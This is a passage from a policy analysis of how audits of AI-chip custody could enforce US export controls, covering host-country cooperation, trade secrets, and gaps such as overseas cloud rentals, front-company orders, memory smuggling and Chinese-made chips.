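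A licence exception could extend audits to some sites abroad, such as American-owned data centres in Malaysia, if companies had to admit auditors to keep it. A company that refused could still apply for a licence in the ordinary way, so BIS wouldn't have to prove wrongdoing to withdraw the exception.

Both options are easy to reverse. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its worldwide AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, announced in May that it would not enforce it, and rescinded it in November 2026. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the replacement. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the replacement. Audit firms may hesitate to train inspectors for a market that could disappear within months.

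A statute would be more stable and could cover sales that need no licence, but it would take longer. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the June version would give BIS a year after enactment to issue its final rule, so the rule would come in late 2027 at the earliest. It would make sense to begin with licence conditions and use the new law, if it passes, to build the registry.

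### What Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia would have to allow

Each of these governments would have to allow something different, because each hosts a different part of the chain.

Taiwan matters most for production, because an auditor would need to recount wafers and watch workers destroy rejects inside TSMC's plants. US law can restrict where TSMC's chips go, but it doesn't give an American auditor the right to enter a plant in Hsinchu. Taiwan would have to authorise the visits, or accredit auditors itself and share their findings. Its customs officers would also need to check export permits against the registry. That check could have flagged the 16 servers that allegedly went directly to China.

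In Singapore, an auditor would mostly need access to the books and warehouses of distributors and cloud companies. Singapore has some experience working with US investigators. ALX Solutions failed a BIS end-use check there, and according to Tom's Hardware, both countries have been investigating Megaspeed for more than a year. Routine audits would go further, because companies not under suspicion would have to give their sales records to a firm that reports to a foreign government. Singapore would have to make clear that this didn't break its confidentiality or data-protection laws.

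Malaysia hosts many of the data centres where auditors would count chips. In November 2026 its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. If Malaysia shared those figures, an auditor could check a company's list of chips against another source. Without them, the auditor would still depend mainly on the company and its suppliers.

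The hardest case for Malaysia is a sale between two companies in Kuala Lumpur, one of which has a Chinese parent. The sale may violate US export controls without breaking Malaysian law, so Malaysia would be letting a private firm report lawful local business to the US government. It might agree to this in exchange for easier access to chips, but the objection is reasonable, and better auditing methods would not resolve it.

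The United States has a lot of leverage. When BIS reviews a licence for one of the five countries, it considers how well that country's export controls work and how far it cooperates on enforcement. BIS also says countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under US export rules.

But threats could make the audits worse. If every diversion an auditor finds counts against the host country, officials there have a reason to keep auditors away from suspicious sites. BIS could reduce that risk by counting a diversion as evidence of cooperation when local authorities helped uncover it. Inspectors from both countries could also visit sites together, so that both governments learn of a problem at the same time.

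### Auditors under an international agreement

A US-run scheme is possible because the United States controls access to chips that buyers want. BIS could choose the auditors, read their reports and stop the next shipment without anyone else's approval. But this wouldn't work if the United States and China, for example, both agreed to limit their AI chips, because neither would accept inspectors appointed by the other.

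A treaty would require reversing some of these rules. The January rule accepts only labs with American headquarters and no Chinese control, a restriction that a treaty partner would see as biased. The Chip Security Act's June text excludes chips in the United States, but China would presumably insist on counting those first. Auditors would have to send their reports to every party at once, and no single government could be allowed to dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome finding.

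An international body could employ the inspectors, as the IAEA does, and let each country object to particular people. To stop a government from rejecting every competent inspector, the treaty could limit the number of objections, and the body could draw each team at random from the remaining names. The treaty would give inspectors a right of entry, so they wouldn't depend on a clause in a sales contract.

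Enforcement under an international scheme would be slower and less certain. BIS can refuse a licence on its own, while an international body may need its members to agree on a response, which a government under criticism can block, as the Kimberley Process shows. For the current smuggling problem, a US-run scheme with host countries' consent is more realistic. It would be easier to convert into an international one later if BIS kept the record in a form that other governments could check.

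### Trade secrets and customers' privacy

Companies have good reasons to keep some custody data secret. If an auditor records how many dies a plant tests and how many it rejects, anyone who sees the figures can calculate the plant's yield, the share of its dies that work. Competitors would find that very useful, and they would also like to see a server maker's customer list.

An auditor could keep the detailed figures and tell BIS only whether they balance. But BIS would then have trouble checking the auditor's work, and a US court could still order an American audit firm to hand over its files. It might be better to let a small recheck team see the original figures at the plant, without taking copies away.

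Data centres raise a different concern, confidentiality, because their customers may be hospitals, banks or AI companies with valuable models. Custody auditors don't need to see customers' data or models. Keeping the physical audit separate from checks for prohibited remote users would make it easier to accept. Under the June text of the Chip Security Act, Commerce would work out how companies should share information securely and how the rules can apply in countries that restrict the transfer of data abroad.

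### Chinese fears of tracking and hidden access

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. Chinese officials worry that a chip able to report its location might also leak data or let someone abroad switch it off.

The fear of a remote off switch looks exaggerated for the tools now available. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that NVIDIA's open-source software can't disable a chip. Huizenga's text says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a feature that restricts where a chip works, or physical hardware changes for location checks.

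Open-source monitoring software still doesn't reveal what the chip's own circuits and firmware can do, and a list of where a country's AI chips are is valuable intelligence even if nobody can switch them off. US authorities have also secretly put trackers in some chip shipments. A human auditor avoids most of the technical suspicion, since counting servers requires no new software, but China would have to let the auditor in, which it might consider worse.

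### Rivals, cost and delay

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that tight export restrictions push foreign buyers towards Chinese competitors such as Huawei. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) made a broader case against the worldwide rule that BIS has since rescinded. It objected that the rule covered mainstream products, including consumer ones, regardless of cluster size, and said the rule could undermine American leadership.

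This is a good argument against licensing every chip everywhere, but a weaker one against auditing large data centres. Inspections would cost a large buyer a tiny fraction of what it paid for its chips, and AMD's customers would face the same inspections. Switching to Chinese chips also carries a legal risk. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS, in guidance from May 2025, presumes that dealing in certain China-linked AI chips violates US export controls.

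NVIDIA is also imposing similar burdens itself, through its tracking tool and planned site inspections. The company would struggle to argue that these checks are acceptable when its own staff do them but would drive buyers away if an independent auditor did. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, NVIDIA has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse.

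Huizenga's text would let Commerce waive the requirements if the concern about rivals turns out to be justified. Commerce would assess foreign competitors' chips every year, and could grant a waiver if the requirements placed an undue burden on American companies and other export powers weren't enough to deal with the foreign chips. It would first have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

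Delay is a more serious objection than the cost of audits. Suppose a data centre orders 7,100 chips that could each earn $3 an hour. If a licence review delays them by 30 days, the operator loses about $15 million in revenue. A year of inspections would cost $18,000 at Grunewald and Aarne's price. Congress raised BIS's budget by 23% for fiscal 2026, but the November rule will bring many more applications.

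Most of this delay would come from the licence, since the audit mainly happens after delivery. A record of clean audits could shorten the wait. BIS could promise a decision within, say, ten working days to buyers whose chips had all been present at several unannounced visits, and use the time saved on new companies with large orders. The June text includes a similar idea in its request that Commerce consider whether chips with security mechanisms could go to more countries under lighter controls.

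## What would a sound custody chain still miss?

Suppose every entry in the ledger is true, every auditor is honest, and every restricted chip is in the rack where it belongs. Chinese companies would still have most of the computing power they use today. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from spring 2026, divides that power by source:

| Source | Median, in H100-equivalents | Range |
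|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |

A custody scheme targets the smuggled chips, which make up about 16% of the total, or about a fifth if Epoch AI's higher median for smuggling is right. A second ChinaTalk writer estimated the total from what China's AI models need and also got about 2.8 million, which supports the total but not the split between sources.

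### Renting chips that never move

A company in Shanghai can rent servers in Malaysia, upload its data, train a model and download the result. The chips stay in their racks and keep the same owner. An auditor can count them, open the servers and time their signals without finding anything wrong, because none of those tests depends on who is logged in.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, planned to use about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia this way, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. The chips would belong to Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian firm, so a custody audit would report none missing. That is more than a fifth of the number of chips Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved in 2024. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s through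 a Japanese provider. These rentals were legal at the time.

Remote access is the largest and least certain item in ChinaTalk's table. ChinaTalk assigned a range to each known cluster, then multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives only a lower bound of 670,000 H100-equivalents and an upper bound of nine million. The upper bound is so high because the main American cloud companies own about 16 million H100-equivalents and don't publish how many of them Chinese customers rent.

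### Checking the customers

To check whether a data centre is within the November 2026 rule's limit on renting to Chinese companies, an auditor would need its customer records as well as its list of chips.

The names in those records may not show who uses the chips. Morales (2026) reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that ByteDance used more than 2,000 B200s at a Norwegian data centre run by the British company Nscale. The named customer was Spring, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore. Spring provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, but Nscale's filings for an American share offering did not mention ByteDance directly. An auditor would have had to find out who owned Spring.

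A data centre's customer may also be serving the barred company. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the rule covers a customer outside China that trains or supplies models for a Chinese user. Data centres may therefore need to know whom their customers serve, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give them that information.

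A Chinese company could also stay below the limit, equivalent to about 300 B200s, at each of many sites. For example, it could rent 250 from each of 20 unrelated providers and have 5,000 in total. BIS combines data centres that share workloads when it applies the limit, but the company could run separate jobs at each one. Only someone who compared all 20 providers' customer lists would notice.

Checking customers would cost more than counting chips. If an auditor spent two days a year on each of a site's 20 largest customers, at $1,000 a day, the checks would cost $40,000 a site each year. For 140 sites that share a million chips, the total would be $5.6 million a year, or about 0.01% of the chips' price. The commercial cost could be larger. Tan expects most of the work to fall on cloud companies, and warns that the expense could push foreign data centres towards Chinese chips.

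NVIDIA itself now requires partners to provide 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*. At a site with 36,000 chips, Chinese customers could still rent more than 17,000, and NVIDIA would need the billing records to enforce the requirement.

### Checking the work

An operator could also hide a customer by leaving it off the list. Scher and Thiergart describe a check they call compute accounting, in which a data centre records what its chips do and shows that too few hours are left over for prohibited work. It resembles the reconciliation of stock:

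chip-hours available = hours rented out + operator's own use + idle time + repairs

A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose its records show 5 million rented out, 0.5 million used by the operator, and 0.7 million idle or under repair. The missing million hours are enough to run about 1,390 chips all month. The operator could claim that those chips were idle too, but electricity meter readings might show otherwise.

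Finding out what the chips were computing is much harder. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a verifier rerun some of the declared jobs in a data centre that everyone trusts, but nobody has built one yet. They think power readings alone would be a poor way to identify the type of job if a government was trying to disguise it. A more promising idea is to restrict the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. Each group could still answer users' questions, but the groups couldn't exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently.

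For export controls, customer checks should come first. Under the November rule, whether a rental is legal depends mostly on who is renting the chips, so inspecting what the chips run would expose customers' models without settling the question. The main exception is commercial recommender systems, such as software that ranks social media posts, which the rule exempts. The exemption doesn't cover systems that generate text or images, so an auditor would have to know what the chips were running to check whether it applied.

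### A true record of a false customer

Chips made by TSMC reached Huawei, a Chinese company under US sanctions, through an intermediary design firm. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that such cases were possible because TSMC and competing foundries, which make chips to customers' designs, relied largely on the customers' own descriptions of what those designs could do. A front company could order an AI processor and describe it as something less powerful.

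A perfect count would not have helped, because the ledger would have shown that the design firm received every good die TSMC made. If the scheme covered only restricted chips, there might have been no ledger, since the false description made the chips look unrestricted.

This gap is hard to measure separately from China's own production. ChinaTalk counts about 1.25 million Huawei Ascend processors, equivalent to 700,000 H100s, as Chinese-made, but some of them may contain dies from TSMC.

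BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) introduced new checks for foundries and packaging companies in response. As CSIS explains, a foundry needs a trusted company to vouch for the performance of any processor made with 16-nanometre or finer technology, even if the processor is unrestricted. BIS tightened these checks in November 2026 for designers from China and some other countries.

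A custody scheme should likewise open a record for every large, advanced die, whatever the customer calls it. An independent laboratory could test samples, as one already must for H200 exports to China, and an auditor could ask the design firm who buys its products. Twenty days' work on each designer would cost about $20,000 a year. Tracking dies that turn out to be harmless would cost more, so the scheme would need a minimum die size. If a die later turned up inside a Huawei processor, its identifier would lead back to the order.

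### Memory outside the controlled category

In November 2026, several outlets repeated a report that smugglers were getting restricted high-bandwidth memory into China by packaging it with weak processors. The rules classify such a package mainly by its processor, so it can look like an ordinary chip. TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* notes that this applies only if processing is the package's dominant function, which is hard to argue here. IBTimes UK's *Smugglers Reportedly Pair $4,000 AI Memory With Cheap Server Chips* reports that no agency or public court record has confirmed the scheme.

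The reports give prices but no volumes. One broker said the price of a memory stack had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* adds that Huawei has reportedly told customers to find their own memory for its next processor. Smuggled memory could therefore let China finish more of its own AI chips, even if no NVIDIA chips went missing.

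A ledger could include memory, because three companies, all outside China, make nearly all of it. Each AI processor needs six to eight stacks, so a scheme covering a million processors would have to track six to eight million stacks. Following batches to the packaging plant would be cheaper than following each stack. The auditor could then question a designer who ordered expensive memory for a processor too weak to use it. But BIS would have to extend the audit duty to packages that it now treats as unrestricted, and honest designers would bear some of the cost.

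### Chips already sold

Auditors can't enrol chips that smugglers have already taken to China. These chips will remain useful for years, although they will matter less as faster chips come out.

Regulators can still act on some of the older stock, though. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* (2026) cites a claim that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries bought hundreds of thousands of advanced chips while US enforcement policy was unclear. The number comes from a single source. In May, BIS (2026) confirmed that such sales need a licence wherever the subsidiary is. But data centres that received chips without a valid licence may keep using them until BIS decides otherwise, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026).

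BIS could make registration a condition of that leniency. The first count would take longer than an ordinary inspection, because an auditor would have to read every chip's identifier instead of a sample. At two minutes a server, one inspector would need about four days for a site with 7,100 chips, which would cost roughly $4,000. Registering a million chips at 140 such sites would cost about $560,000, plus travel.

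### Buyers inside the United States

A sale to a company in California isn't an export, even if the buyer has a Chinese parent. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* describes RiCloud AI, a data-centre company in San Jose whose parent is based in Shenzhen. RiCloud became an NVIDIA partner within ten weeks of incorporating and later agreed to lease 300 B300 servers to a Taiwanese company known mainly for importing whisky. The US government has not accused RiCloud or its parent of wrongdoing.

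The other company, Aivres, is not on a US blacklist, but parts of its owner, the Chinese server maker Inspur, are. CBS News cites a New York Times analysis that found Aivres had exported about $3 billion worth of computers with NVIDIA's Blackwell chips to Southeast Asia in under two years. At $50,000 a chip, that would be about 60,000 chips. The computers went to Aolani and Megaspeed, which served ByteDance and Alibaba. An audit that began with the Malaysian importer would have had no record of who held the chips in California.

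NVIDIA's accounts give a rough upper limit for this kind of purchase. When the company began classifying customers by headquarters instead of billing address, its reported 2024 sales to Chinese companies rose by $7.9 billion. Some of that was for unrestricted products, and some of the buyers were in Singapore or elsewhere.

Covering American buyers would require a new law and greatly enlarge the scheme. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If sites are similar in size, adding American sites to those in the remaining 18% would mean about five times as many inspections. Registering every American chip but inspecting only resellers and foreign-owned companies would cost less.

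### Small orders

The small lots that investigators have documented are worth little in total. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* describes how Chinese universities bought NVIDIA chips as minor items in large contracts with many suppliers. An earlier C4ADS search covering several years found only $6.48 million of these purchases.

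Exempting orders below a set size could make this route much bigger. Under the worldwide rule that BIS has since rescinded, a company in most countries could have bought about 1,700 H100-equivalents without a licence. CSIS warned that a buyer that had used up its allowance might buy through another company. Sixty companies could together have bought 100,000.

The remedy is to register every restricted chip and add up holdings by ultimate owner. Registration is cheap, and remote checks could replace most visits to the smallest buyers.

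### Chips made in China

China's own chips are the second-largest item in ChinaTalk's table, and the one a US-run scheme is least likely to cover. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that, excluding smuggled and rented chips, Huawei has overtaken NVIDIA as China's leading source of computing power. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips always perform as advertised, so the table may overstate their value.

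However large their budget, auditors could inspect Chinese chip plants only if the Chinese government agreed, presumably under a treaty that also let inspectors into American plants. Until then, they could only monitor what the plants need from abroad, such as memory and dies ordered through front companies.

### When one route closes

Better audits could drive buyers from smuggled chips to one of these other routes, much as importers in the Philippines moved to duty-free zones when the government began inspecting smaller shipments. There are already signs of this. Jacobs, in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, cites a Financial Times report that Chinese companies trained more of their models in Southeast Asia after Washington restricted NVIDIA's H20 chip in April 2025. Head Topics' *Chinese AI Firms Seek Overseas Nvidia Capacity* reports that in November 2026, the prospect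 of tighter rules led Chinese companies to ask about reserving foreign computing power and traders to stockpile chips. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and neither measures how much demand moved.

The effect of audits on China's access to compute depends heavily on how much of the loss buyers replace by renting. ChinaTalk's median estimate is that 312,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China in 2025. If audits had stopped half of that, China would have received 156,000 fewer. But if buyers had replaced two-thirds of the loss by renting, the net reduction would have been 52,000.

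Even so, a rented chip is better for the US government than a smuggled one, because BIS can tell a cloud company to stop serving a customer but can't recall a server from Shenzhen. Replacing smuggled chips with Huawei's would be worse than replacing them with rented ones, because the United States would lose that leverage. If BIS polices only foreign data centres, Chinese companies may rent from American ones instead, so Tan argues for closing both routes together.

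An audit scheme can also be useful without catching every chip. CSIS calls export controls "speed bumps" rather than walls, and an audit can make smuggling slower and more expensive. Suppose a convincing front company, with an office, a lease and a few bribes, costs $2 million to set up. If the company places ten orders for 20 servers each before anyone notices, the setup adds $10,000 to the cost of each server. If an auditor exposes it after the first order, the setup adds $100,000, about a third of the alleged profit per server in the Taiwanese case.

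Smugglers could pass some of that cost on to their customers. Higher prices might attract new smugglers, but Chinese buyers would also get fewer chips for their money. Epoch AI thinks smuggling is unlikely to supply the millions of chips that Chinese companies would need to catch up with the largest American cloud companies. An audit scheme would therefore be valuable even if it only stopped smuggling from growing.

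Many buyers would presumably switch to renting chips abroad if smuggled servers became much more expensive. At $3 an hour per chip, the $1 million or so that a smuggled B300 server costs in China would rent eight chips for nearly five years. But Tan notes that some uses, such as autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions, require the chips themselves. Buyers who need chips for those purposes would have to pay the smugglers' higher prices or make do with Chinese chips.
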